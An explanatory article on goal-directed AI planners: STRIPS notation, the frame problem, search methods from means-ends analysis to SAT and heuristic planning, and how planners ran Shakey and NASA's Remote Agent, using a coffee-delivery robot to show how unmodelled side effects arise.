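# Goal-directed planning systems in AI and the risks of letting them act in the real world

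## What is a goal-directed planning system?

A goal-directed planning system, or planner, is a computer program that works out which actions to take to reach a goal. The user describes the starting state, the goal (a condition that should hold at the end), and the possible actions with their effects. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built planners since the late 1950s and have used them to control robots, spacecraft and computers, mostly without harm. Some researchers also argue that a capable planner with the power to act could cause unintended damage. Their argument depends on how planners represent goals and actions.

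Most programs follow steps their programmers wrote out, rather than planning their own. Marvin Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, called this style "do now" programming: do this, do that, repeat until something happens. Anyone who writes this way has to picture every move in advance, and so finds it hard to see how a program could do something its programmer never thought of. Minsky's counterexample was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the late 1950s. Each of its rules paired a type of gap between the present situation and the desired one with a method for closing it, such as going through a door if you are on the wrong side of it. The program applied a rule whenever it fitted, so the programmer did not have to foresee when that would be. Minsky considered the program a landmark because it showed how programmers could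 write a program to solve a problem they cannot solve themselves, by specifying what kinds of things to try without knowing which of them will work.

Planners are useful because people can give them a goal without writing out the steps. This also makes planners hard to vouch for, because people may not have looked at the steps, as they would have if they had written them.

### States, actions and goals

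Suppose a robot has to bring coffee from a kitchen to an office. Its planner works from a *domain model*, which lists the facts that can change and describes how each action affects them. These facts, such as "the vase is intact", are called *fluents*. A *state* specifies whether each fluent is true or false at one moment. It leaves out anything the model doesn't list, which might include the colour of the carpet.

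The actions could be described in a large lookup table with a row for each action in each state. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* gives the example of a robot that delivers coffee and mail. Four locations and four yes-or-no facts give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states, and adding one more feature, such as the robot's power level, means rewriting all of them.

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson devised a much more compact notation at the Stanford Research Institute while working on Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes each action by a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. For example, to push a box from m to n, the robot and the box must both be at m. Afterwards the program deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n.

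The original program stored its facts as formulas of predicate logic. Later researchers mostly use a simpler version built from plain sets. In the form given by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a STRIPS problem has four parts, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a finite set of fluents.
- I is the set of fluents that are true at the start. Every fluent outside it counts as false.
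- A is a finite set of actions. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a).
- G, the goal, is the set of fluents that must be true at the end.

A state s is any subset of F. An action is available in s only if s contains everything in Pre(a), and it then produces the new state

result(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

An action changes the state by removing everything on its delete list, then adding everything on its add list, and leaving the rest unchanged. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each available when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing all of G. That final state may contain other things too, and this kind of goal puts no condition on the states along the way. The textbook calls it an achievement goal and distinguishes it from a maintenance goal, which must hold in every state the robot passes through and is often used for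 safety.

### The coffee and the vase

The coffee errand needs seven fluents and five actions. At the start, the robot and the coffee are in the kitchen and the vase is intact. The goal is a single fluent, "coffee delivered".

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | robot in kitchen, coffee in kitchen | robot has coffee | coffee in kitchen |
| Cross hall | robot in kitchen | robot in office | robot in kitchen, vase intact |
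| Walk corridor | robot in kitchen | robot in corridor | robot in kitchen |
| Enter office | robot in corridor | robot in office | robot in corridor |
| Hand over | robot in office, robot has coffee | coffee delivered | robot has coffee |

The route through the hall is shorter, but the robot knocks over a vase as it crosses. The corridor is longer and has no vase. Seven fluents allow 2⁷ = 128 states, most of which are impossible, such as those with the robot in two rooms at once. The robot can reach only ten states from this starting point, and exactly two plans reach the goal.

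Plan A is pick up, cross hall, hand over. After the first action, the state is {robot in kitchen, robot has coffee, vase intact}. Crossing the hall changes it to {robot in office, robot has coffee}, and handing over the coffee changes it to {robot in office, coffee delivered}. Plan B is pick up, walk corridor, enter office, hand over. It ends in {robot in office, coffee delivered, vase intact}.

Both final states contain "coffee delivered", so both sequences are valid plans. Which one the robot gets depends on what its designers designed the planner to look for. The 1971 program counted a problem as solved once it had produced any state in which the goal held. A planner of that kind might return either plan, depending on its search order. Other planners look for the best plan. Dana Nau's *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), a set of lecture slides for a current textbook, calls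 a solution shortest if no other has fewer actions, and optimal if no other has a lower total cost. The cost can be money, time or something else. When nobody specifies it, every action costs 1, so the shortest plan is also optimal.

Under that default, Plan A has a cost of 3 and Plan B has a cost of 4, so a planner that seeks the lowest-cost plan always returns Plan A. Every action in Plan B is needed to deliver the coffee, but the plan takes one more step than Plan A. That extra step decides the choice because neither the goal nor the costs include the vase. The model does include the vase, and the planner predicts that Plan A will break it, but this prediction doesn't affect which plan it chooses.

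### The frame problem

In the formula, any fluent missing from an action's two lists keeps its old value, so walking down the corridor leaves the vase alone even though the table doesn't list this. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) call this rule the "STRIPS assumption" and describe it, along with the notation for actions, as arguably the key technical contribution of their work. They adopted the rule to get round the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had identified in 1969.

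The difficulty arises when a programmer describes actions in ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved into the garden, a person would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. The rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" for each property that each action leaves unchanged, which means nearly M × N axioms for M actions and N properties. Even the coffee errand has 5 × 7 = 35 pairs of action and fluent. The table lists 11 changes, so a version in pure logic would need 24 more statements, each saying that an action leaves a fluent unchanged.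 According to Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 paper, the frame problem kept Cordell Green's planner, which relied entirely on theorem proving, from solving anything nontrivial.

The STRIPS assumption replaces all 24 statements with one rule. It was a practical fix rather than a theory, and Fikes and Nilsson later called their solution "vague and flawed". A satisfactory formal account took many years. Logicians have since more or less solved the technical problem, but philosophers still argue about the broader problem of how any reasoner could tell which of its beliefs an action has affected. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates its record of the cup's position, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

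The assumption can hide harm because the planner treats whatever the model leaves out as unchanged. In the textbook chapter's example, the rule that the delivery robot keeps its coffee until it delivers it also implies that the robot cannot drop the coffee and that nobody can steal it. Similarly, if "vase intact" is missing from the coffee model's delete list for crossing the hall, the planner will predict an intact vase at the end of Plan A, but the real robot will still knock it over. If the model doesn't include the vase at all, the planner cannot represent the damage. Klassen and colleagues suspect that this last case is the usual one. People typically build planning models by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects, which may be why classical planning researchers have given side effects so little attention.

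### What classical planning assumes

STRIPS became the standard framework for *classical planning*, which makes several simplifying assumptions. The world has finitely many states, and the planner has full knowledge of the current one. Every action has exactly one predictable result. A single actor does one thing at a time, and its actions take no time. Nothing changes unless the actor changes it.

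None of these assumptions holds in an office, where somebody shuts the door, the coffee cools, or a colleague picks up the cup. Fikes and Nilsson concede that STRIPS was extremely limited, and suggest that assumptions this severe were perhaps necessary for any early progress on such a hard problem. Nau considers the resulting errors tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. Engineers can sometimes meet these conditions by making the environment fit the model. Another set of slides, Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describes warehouses where mobile robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor, slide under portable shelving units and carry them to human pickers. A robot in somebody's home lacks this advantage, and the severity of its errors depends on what it can break.

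### Making a plan and carrying it out

A plan is a list of actions, and it has no effect until an *executor* carries it out. The executor may be a machine, another program or a person. The 1971 paper already separates planning from execution. Applying an operator during planning changes the program's model, while running the matching "action routine" moves the robot. Nau describes the division as one between deciding what actions to perform and deciding how to perform them. "Enter office" is one line in Plan B, but a real robot may have to work out what type of door it faces, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull. The gripper may slip, or the door may be locked.

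Shakey often ended up in a state its planner had not predicted, so Fikes and Nilsson added an execution monitor. For each point in the plan, the monitor had a kernel, a short list of the facts that the remaining steps depended on. After every action, it checked whether the goal was already true, then worked backwards through the kernels, starting with the one before the last step. It resumed the plan from the first true kernel it found, and called for a new plan if none was true. This let the robot skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. Checking only the kernels also saved effort, because most facts about a room don't affect whether a plan succeeds.

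In the coffee example, the vase is one of those facts. Once the robot has crossed the hall, the kernel for the rest of Plan A is "robot in office, robot has coffee". If the coffee has spilled on the way, no kernel holds and the monitor triggers replanning. A broken vase doesn't affect the kernel, so the robot carries on even if the model had wrongly predicted that the vase would survive. The monitor checks only the conditions that the rest of the plan needs to reach the goal.

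### In what sense the program has a goal

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "GOAL" and "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names were accurate. He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces his complaint as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later quoted it.

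The goal in a STRIPS problem passes that test in a modest way. If G is renamed G0034, the planner returns exactly the same plans. G is the condition that the program checks states against, and the program's behavior depends on it. If "vase intact" is added to G, Plan A no longer qualifies and the planner returns Plan B. McCarthy wanted a similar link before calling a machine's output deliberate. The output had to be one that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that speaking of a machine's beliefs or wants is legitimate when the words express the same information about the machine as they would about a person, and useful when they help people understand, predict or repair it.

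McCarthy deliberately set a low standard, under which even a thermostat can have beliefs. The standard does not require feelings, and McCarthy thought human-like motives such as love and hate were unnecessary for intelligent behaviour. Nau likewise tells students that deliberation, in the sense that matters for planning, need not imply consciousness. Saying that the coffee robot's planner has a goal therefore describes how the program selects actions. An observer who has never seen the code can use this description to predict that, if all goes well, the coffee will reach the office, but not to predict what will happen to the vase.

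## How does a planner find its plan, and how have the methods improved?

The coffee robot can reach only ten states, so a program could solve its errand by trying every possibility. That approach fails on larger problems. If a planner can choose from b actions at each step, there are bⁿ sequences of n actions, so with ten actions there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences. Most work on planning algorithms has gone into finding a plan while examining only a tiny share of these sequences.

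### Reducing differences

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described an early method for finding a plan, called *means-ends analysis*. The General Problem Solver used it to reduce the differences between the present situation and the goal. If the action that would reduce a difference isn't possible yet, the program makes the action's preconditions a new subgoal and applies the same method to it.

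In the coffee errand, only "hand over" achieves the goal, and it requires the robot to have the coffee and to be in the office. Suppose the program works on the coffee first. The robot can do "pick up" at once, so the program applies that action to its model. The remaining difference is that the robot is in the kitchen instead of the office. "Cross hall" removes that difference in one step. "Enter office" would also remove it, but adds the subgoal of getting the robot into the corridor first. If the program prefers actions that are already possible, it chooses "cross hall" and then "hand over", which completes Plan A. The program doesn't consider the broken vase, because it isn't a difference between the state and the goal.

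If the program works on "robot in office" first, it sends the robot across the hall without the coffee. No action in the model leads back to the kitchen, so the program has to discard this partial plan and try again. Means-ends analysis narrows the choice of actions, but a program that uses it can still waste a lot of effort by working on subgoals in the wrong order.

Later planners made the backward step exact. Let G be the set of facts still needed. If action a adds at least one of them and deletes none, then the facts needed before a are

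Pre(a) ∪ (G \ Add(a)).

Applying this to "hand over" turns {coffee delivered} into {robot in office, robot has coffee}. "Cross hall" turns that into {robot in kitchen, robot has coffee}, and "pick up" turns it into {robot in kitchen, coffee in kitchen}. Both facts hold at the start, so the search ends. Working backwards often saves effort because many actions are possible in a typical state, but only a few contribute to the goal.

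### Plans from proofs

A program can also get a plan out of a mathematical proof. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gave a theorem prover three statements: an object is at b in state s₁, pushing it from b to c puts it at c, and pushing it from c to d puts it at d. The prover then had to show that there is some state in which the object is at d. It assumed the opposite and derived a contradiction, filling in part of the unknown state as it went. The result was

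s = push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁)),

which is a two-step plan if you read it from the inside out. The same machinery could produce plans with a branch in them ("if at b, do this, otherwise do that") and even write simple computer programs.

This generality had drawbacks. Green needed a frame axiom saying that objects the robot didn't push stayed where they were, and admitted that it could be false, since the pushed object might bump into another. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, added that the prover's efficiency depended heavily on how the user phrased the problem in logic, and that the most natural phrasing was sometimes impractical. Green had run into this with a robot that needed a ramp to get onto a platform. A special axiom about ramps gave a quick answer. More general axioms about slopes and surfaces would let the robot recognise any usable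 ramp, but Green warned that the prover might then have to rederive a good part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

In STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson kept the theorem prover but used it only to answer questions about one state at a time, such as whether the goal holds there. A separate search, modelled on the General Problem Solver, moves from state to state. To find a difference between the current state and the goal, the program tries to prove the goal from the facts in that state. If the proof fails, the unfinished proof serves as the difference. The program then looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, so nobody has to write a table of which actions reduce which differences. That action's preconditions become the next subgoal.

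The change made longer plans possible. Green's prover had solved a simple, two-action version of a task in which a robot gathers three boxes, but it failed on a harder version. STRIPS easily found a four-action plan. On a more realistic version of the task, STRIPS took 66 seconds of computing time, about 50 of them on proofs, and generated only the subproblems on the way to the solution.

A third task was to turn on a light switch high on a wall. The STRIPS plan has the robot go to a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push the box to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. Turning on the light requires the robot to be on a box and the box to be next to the switch. The plan achieves the first condition too early and has to undo it to achieve the second. Fikes and Nilsson later pointed out that STRIPS also chose actions by their add lists and ignored their delete lists, so an action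 chosen to supply one fact could remove another that the proof depended on.

### Causal links and threats

Changing the order of the subgoals doesn't always solve this problem. In a well-known puzzle, block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that puts A on B first has to take it off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. The planner has to mix work on the two subgoals by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

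Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH, built in 1974, searched through unfinished plans instead of states. It could add an action without immediately deciding when it should happen. Researchers call this *partial-order planning* because the plan specifies the order of some actions and leaves the rest open. Austin Tate's planner NONLIN (1977) recorded why each action was in the plan, to keep the actions from interfering with one another. A *causal link* records that one action, the producer, makes a fact true so that another action, the consumer, can use it. A *threat* is a third action that makes the fact false and could happen between the two. The planner can remove the threat by placing that action before the producer or after the consumer. If neither order is possible, it has to change an earlier choice.

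A partial-order planner could solve the coffee errand as follows:

1. It begins with two dummy actions. "Start" adds all the initial facts, and "finish" has the goal, "coffee delivered", as its precondition.
2. It inserts "hand over", which adds "coffee delivered", and records a causal link from "hand over" to "finish".
3. "Hand over" needs two facts. The planner inserts "pick up" to supply "robot has coffee" and "cross hall" to supply "robot in office", and records a link for each. It doesn't yet decide which comes first.
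4. Both new actions need "robot in kitchen", and "pick up" also needs "coffee in kitchen". "Start" supplies these facts, which gives three more links.
5. "Cross hall" deletes "robot in kitchen" and could still come before "pick up", so it threatens the link from "start" to "pick up". Nothing can come before "start", so the planner places "cross hall" after "pick up".

Every precondition now has a link and no threats remain, so the planner returns Plan A. It worked on the subgoals without fixing their order, then ordered them to resolve the threat.

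"Cross hall" also deletes "vase intact", but that isn't a threat because causal links protect only the facts the plan uses. If the user adds "vase intact" to the goal, the planner records a link for it from "start" to "finish". "Cross hall" now threatens this link, and the planner can't move it outside the link because no action can come before "start" or after "finish". The planner has to drop the action and use the corridor.

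### Breaking a task into subtasks

Sacerdoti and Tate also used what researchers now call *hierarchical task network planning*. The user gives the planner a task and *methods*, which are recipes for breaking tasks into smaller ones. "Deliver coffee" might become "pick up", "go to office" and "hand over". "Go to office" might have two methods, one through the hall and one along the corridor. The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only ordinary actions are left, and tries another method when one fails.

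Good methods greatly reduce the search, because the planner ignores any sequence of actions they don't generate. They also give people more control. If no method goes through the hall, a strict planner of this kind will never cross it, even though the action is still in the model. But somebody has to write the methods, which brings back some of the work that giving the program a goal was supposed to save. Some planners therefore accept incomplete methods and use causal links to fill the gaps.

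### Planning graphs

*Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) presented Graphplan, a planner that works out roughly what could be true at each time before it searches for a plan. It builds a *planning graph*, which alternates between levels of facts and levels of actions. The first level contains the initial facts, the second contains every action those facts allow, the third contains every fact that could then be true, and so on. Facts that an action deletes stay in the graph, since the robot could have chosen not to take that action.

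Without a record of conflicts, this overview would overstate what the planner can achieve. Graphplan therefore marks two actions as *mutually exclusive* if one deletes something the other needs or adds, or if a precondition of one is already marked as exclusive with a precondition of the other. It marks two facts as exclusive if every way of producing one excludes every way of producing the other.

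In the coffee errand, "pick up" and "cross hall" are both possible at step 1, but they are exclusive because "cross hall" deletes "robot in kitchen", which "pick up" needs. "Robot has coffee" and "robot in office" are therefore also exclusive after one step. "Hand over" needs both facts, so Graphplan leaves it out of step 2. After two steps the facts are compatible, because the robot can pick up the coffee and then cross the hall. "Hand over" therefore appears at step 3, and the goal appears after it. Graphplan begins searching backwards through the levels only once the goal has appeared, and it finds Plan A.

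If the search fails, Graphplan adds another level and tries again, so it always finds a plan with the fewest time steps. One step may contain several actions, as long as they don't interfere with each other. In one example, the robot loads all the cargo into the rockets at step 1, moves the rockets at step 2 and unloads them at step 3. The graph grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of steps, but searching it can take exponential time. In Blum and Furst's experiments, Graphplan outperformed two leading planners, Prodigy and UCPOP, on a variety of problems.

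### Planning as satisfiability

Green's idea of planning by logic returned in the 1990s in a simpler form. The planner fixes a number of steps and creates a true-or-false variable for every fact at every moment and every action at every step. For the coffee errand with three steps, that makes 7 × 4 = 28 variables for facts and 5 × 3 = 15 for actions. The planner then adds logical constraints on these variables. If the robot crosses the hall at step 2, it must be in the kitchen just before and in the office just after. A fact can change only if some action changes it. The initial facts must hold at the beginning and the goal at the end.

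A general-purpose program called a satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, then searches for values that meet all the constraints. It finds none for two steps, so the planner tries three. This time the solver finds a solution, and the actions whose variables are true make up Plan A.

According to Kautz (2006), in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, planning as satisfiability began in 1992 as a way to generate interesting test problems for SAT solvers, and didn't look like a practical way to plan. Four years later, Kautz and Selman (1996) reported solving hard planning problems many times faster than the best planners of the day. Weld (1999), in *Recent Advances in AI Planning*, reports that Blackbox, a later program that added Graphplan's exclusion rules, took six minutes to find a 105-action plan in a world with 10¹⁶ possible states. These planners also benefited from general improvements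 in SAT solvers. One airport problem in Kautz's comparison had about 250,000 variables and 13.8 million constraints. Two solvers from 1997 either crashed or ran for 24 hours without an answer, one from 2001 took 847 seconds, and one from 2004 took 13 seconds.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

Another group of planners searches forward from the initial state and uses an estimate, or *heuristic*, to decide which state to explore next. One general method for this is the A* algorithm, which researchers developed during the Shakey project. For each state s it computes

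f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of reaching s and h(s) is the estimated cost from s to the goal. It explores the state with the lowest f(s) first. If h(s) never exceeds the true cost, the plan that A* returns is optimal.

People used to invent such estimates for each type of problem. In the late 1990s, planners began to compute them automatically from the action descriptions by solving a simplified problem, called the *delete relaxation*, in which no action deletes anything. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner entered one such planner, HSP, in a 1998 competition. Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's planner FF then estimated distances by running a version of Graphplan on the simplified problem.

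For the coffee errand, the shortest simplified plan from the initial state is "pick up", "cross hall", "hand over", so h = 3. The robot has three possible first actions:

| First action | Shortest simplified plan from there | h |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | cross hall, hand over | 2 |
| Cross hall | none, because the robot can't get back to the coffee | ∞ |
| Walk corridor | none, for the same reason | ∞ |

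The planner picks up the coffee. From there, "cross hall" leads to a state with h = 1, while "walk corridor" leads to one with h = 2, so the planner explores the hall first and finds Plan A. Means-ends analysis could take the subgoals in the wrong order, but here the estimate rules out both bad first moves.

The estimate can be too low because nothing breaks or runs out in the simplified problem. If the goal also includes "vase intact", the simplified plan still goes through the hall, since crossing it doesn't break the vase in that version. The estimate h therefore stays at 3, although the true value is 4. When the planner applies the real "cross hall", the vase breaks and no action can restore it, so h becomes infinite. The planner then goes back and takes the corridor.

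Finding the shortest simplified plan is hard, but a program can find some simplified plan quickly. FF uses the length of that plan as its estimate. Since the plan may be longer than necessary, the estimate can exceed the number of steps actually needed, and FF trades the guarantee of an optimal plan for speed.

### A common language and a competition

Researchers could compare these planners only if they all accepted the same problems. For the first International Planning Competition in 1998, Drew McDermott and colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, describe STRIPS as a major influence on it. PDDL keeps the description of the actions separate from the particular initial state and goal, so people can reuse one domain model for many problems. "Cross hall" looks like this:

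```
(:action cross-hall
  :precondition (robot-in kitchen)
  :effect (and (robot-in office)
               (not (robot-in kitchen))
               (not (vase-intact))))
```

The facts marked "not" are the delete list. Later versions of PDDL added features such as numbers and actions that take time, and researchers have also used PDDL problems to test language models.

In the 1998 planning competition, Blackbox did about as well as the best entrants, most of which were variants of Graphplan. Kautz called its performance in 2000 "abysmal", and planners based on Graphplan and heuristic search dominated that year. Many researchers dismissed the planning-as-satisfiability approach. But in 2004 a new version, Satplan, won the track for optimal plans by a wide margin, finishing first in five types of problem and second in two.

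Kautz attributed the comeback to better SAT solvers and a change in the competition problems. Most of the earlier problems were easy for forward search with a good heuristic. The organisers of the 2004 round modelled many of theirs on real applications, and these were harder. The rankings therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose, and they don't show that one method is best for planning in general.

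### How hard planning can get

With n fluents there are 2ⁿ possible states, so 50 fluents give about 10¹⁵ states and 300 give about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A planner can't list that many states, but it might be able to find a plan without doing so. It is harder to say whether any method could solve every STRIPS problem efficiently.

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, though nobody had proved this when Bylander wrote.

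Bylander's proof has two parts. The first shows that modest memory is enough. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half separately, splitting it again in the same way. A plan never needs to visit a state twice, so N is less than 2ⁿ, and about n halvings reduce the question to single steps. The program has to remember only one halfway state for each halving, although trying all the possibilities could take an extremely long time. The second part shows that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. Bylander translated each move of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a STRIPS action. A method that solved every planning problem quickly could therefore also quickly predict the result of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory.

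Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Much of the difficulty comes from delete lists. If actions only add facts, a plan never needs more actions than there are facts to add. If the preconditions are also all positive, as in the standard STRIPS notation, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. This makes the delete relaxation fast enough to use at every state.

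One very simple case, in which each action has a single precondition and a single effect, was still open in February 2026, when Edelkamp and colleagues used a SAT solver to look for problems whose shortest plans are as long as possible. With five facts, the longest such plan has 29 actions and passes through 30 of the 32 states. With six facts, it has 39 actions and passes through 40 of the 64 states, a result that took about two weeks to compute on one processor core.

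Bylander considered the results discouraging for planners meant to work in any domain, but they concern the worst case. Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is computationally hard, for example, but a program can quickly find a plan at most twice as long by putting every block on the table and then building the piles from the bottom up. Kautz notes that people and machines solve many everyday planning problems efficiently. If the common belief about PSPACE is right, the theorem means that no planner can be fast on every problem, but a planner could still do well on the problems people actually give it.

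### When actions have uncertain results

All these methods assume that each action has one predictable result. In the early 1990s, some researchers relaxed this assumption by looking for plans whose probability of success exceeded a chosen threshold. A more general approach uses a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states and a set of actions. It also has a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and a *reward function* R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each such step.

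The solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the robot reaches by accident. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The value of a state under that policy satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

For each action, the formula adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state and averages this over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The best action is the one with the highest average. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One standard algorithm starts every state at a value of 0 and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. This takes a long time when there are 2ⁿ states, so large problems require approximations.

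Suppose the coffee robot earns 10 for delivering the coffee and loses 1 for each action, with γ = 1. The hall is slippery, so the robot has a 10% chance of spilling the coffee there, which ends the errand. Once the robot has picked up the coffee, taking the hall is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 10) = 7.1. The corridor takes three steps with no risk of a spill and is worth −3 + 10 = 7. The robot therefore crosses the hall and breaks the vase, because the reward function has no penalty for breaking it.

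A designer can subtract a penalty for breaking the vase, and any penalty above 0.1 makes the corridor the better choice. A penalty of 2, for example, reduces the value of the hall to 5.1. But if the corridor were three steps longer, its value would drop to 4, and the robot would go back to crossing the hall. The planner will break the vase whenever avoiding the damage would lower the plan's value by more than the penalty, whereas a longer corridor could never have justified breaking it when "vase intact" was part of the goal.

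## What happened when planners were put in charge of real machines?

Two teams connected planners to machines and recorded the results in detail. At the Stanford Research Institute, the planner STRIPS chose actions for the robot Shakey, in a project that ran from 1966 to 1972. At NASA, a planner commanded the spacecraft Deep Space 1 during one week in May 1999. Shakey's actions often went wrong, and a software fault on the spacecraft froze the controller while the engine was running. The teams' accounts describe no injuries or lasting damage.

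### Shakey

Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. A large computer controlled it by radio. It had no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe the robot's world as half a dozen rooms containing large painted blocks, and estimate that it probably travelled less than a kilometre in its working life. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that even on "a very good day" it took hours to plan and carry out a block-pushing task.

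The team built two versions of the system. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes the second, from 1971. Its domain model began with 170 logical statements about rooms, doors, walls, boxes and the robot. STRIPS could choose from eight kinds of action, such as going through a door or pushing a box to a given place. Each action ran a prewritten program that broke the action down into rolls and turns.

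*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) gives three reasons why a correct plan could fail: an action might not do what the model predicted, the sensors might supply wrong data, or small mechanical errors might occur. Shakey worked out its position from the movements of its own motors, so its error grew as it drove. The team therefore added to the model an estimate of how far off the recorded position might be, which the software increased after every movement. Once the estimate passed a limit, the robot photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb, calculated its actual position and reset the estimate.

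The execution monitor dealt with other mistakes by checking after each action whether the facts needed for the rest of the plan still held. Fikes works through a task in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The model has box 1 in the wrong place, omits another box and lists a closed door as open.

1. The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into the box that isn't in the model. It backs away, photographs the box and adds it to the model. The monitor finds that the same action is still the right one, so the robot tries again by another route.
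2. It reaches the place where box 1 should be and touches nothing. It takes another picture and corrects the model. Box 1 turns out to be next to box 2 already, so the monitor skips the step of pushing it there.
3. It then finds the door closed. The remaining steps of the plan no longer work, so STRIPS makes a new plan that uses two other doors.

Fikes wrote this as an expected scenario, before any such run. Nilsson's report describes the design of similar experiments, which the team later carried out and filmed. In the first, the robot had to block a doorway with box 2. Its plan led through a "mystery room", whose contents were listed as unknown in the model. While the robot was in there, the experimenters would put a box in front of the next door. The camera software would find the box, name it BOX3, add it to the model and assume that the robot could push it. STRIPS had stored its plan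 with blanks for particular rooms and doors, so the monitor could fill them in differently and send the robot through another room without a new search. In the second experiment, the robot had to clear the door that BOX3 was blocking, and it reused four steps of the earlier plan to get there.

The team admitted that it was perhaps optimistic to assume BOX3 was pushable. A mistake would have done little harm in a laboratory full of painted blocks, but in an ordinary office the new object might be a crate of glassware, and the software would have recorded that as pushable too.

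Shakey is also known for a story in which it fetched a ramp to reach a box. Bill Gates, who visited the laboratory as a high-school student, remembered something similar. He wrote in an email, reproduced by Kuipers and colleagues, that the robot "decided to move things around so it could go up a ramp". Nilsson's report doesn't show whether the first version of the system ever did this, because it covers only the second version, and its experiments involve boxes and doorways.

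The robot had some protection against its own plans. It stopped when a touch sensor met an obstacle, and it backed off six inches if it hit something immovable. Programs could switch off the first reflex but not the second. Each action program kept trying whatever seemed useful in the current state, which could have gone on forever if nothing worked, so the software also ended any program whose actions were achieving nothing.

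### The Remote Agent

Operators normally control a spacecraft by sending it detailed lists of commands to run at set times. NASA's Remote Agent software accepted goals instead. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, report that it had essentially two goals on Deep Space 1: to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

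The planner turned these goals into tasks using a domain model. To work out its orbit, the spacecraft had to photograph certain asteroids, so the planner got a list of targets from the navigation software and added a task for photographing them. The model required the camera to point at an asteroid while photographing it, so the planner added a turn. Thrusting required a steady direction and 2,416 watts of power, and the planner had to keep total demand within what the solar panels could supply. A second program, the executive, broke the tasks down into commands. A third, Livingstone, compared the sensor readings with the model's predictions and suggested repairs when they disagreed.

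The Remote Agent controlled only part of the spacecraft: the engine, the camera, the direction it faced and some power switches. Ordinary flight software did everything else. The Remote Agent's model allowed only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection would shut the Remote Agent down. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain that a small program in the flight software would first cut off its messages and then stop it running. They considered this important in persuading the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

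### Testing a planner whose plans nobody checks

In full autonomy, the planner passed its plans straight to the executive, without people on Earth approving each one first. They could stop the software, but they had no contact with the spacecraft while it was photographing asteroids. The team therefore had to establish beforehand that the planner would behave well in situations nobody had seen.

The team could run few realistic tests because the best test machines contained real flight hardware, ran no faster than real time, and had other users. On one of them, the team managed ten tests in four weeks. It did most of its testing on cheaper computers with simplified simulators, which could finish a six-day scenario in under an hour. On these computers, it ran 269 planner tests for each of six software releases. The team kept the realistic machines for the expected scenario and for safety checks,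 including one in which a script deliberately used up memory, processor time and radio capacity. Engineers also read the commands the software issued in the expected scenario, and a program checked them against the spacecraft's operating rules.

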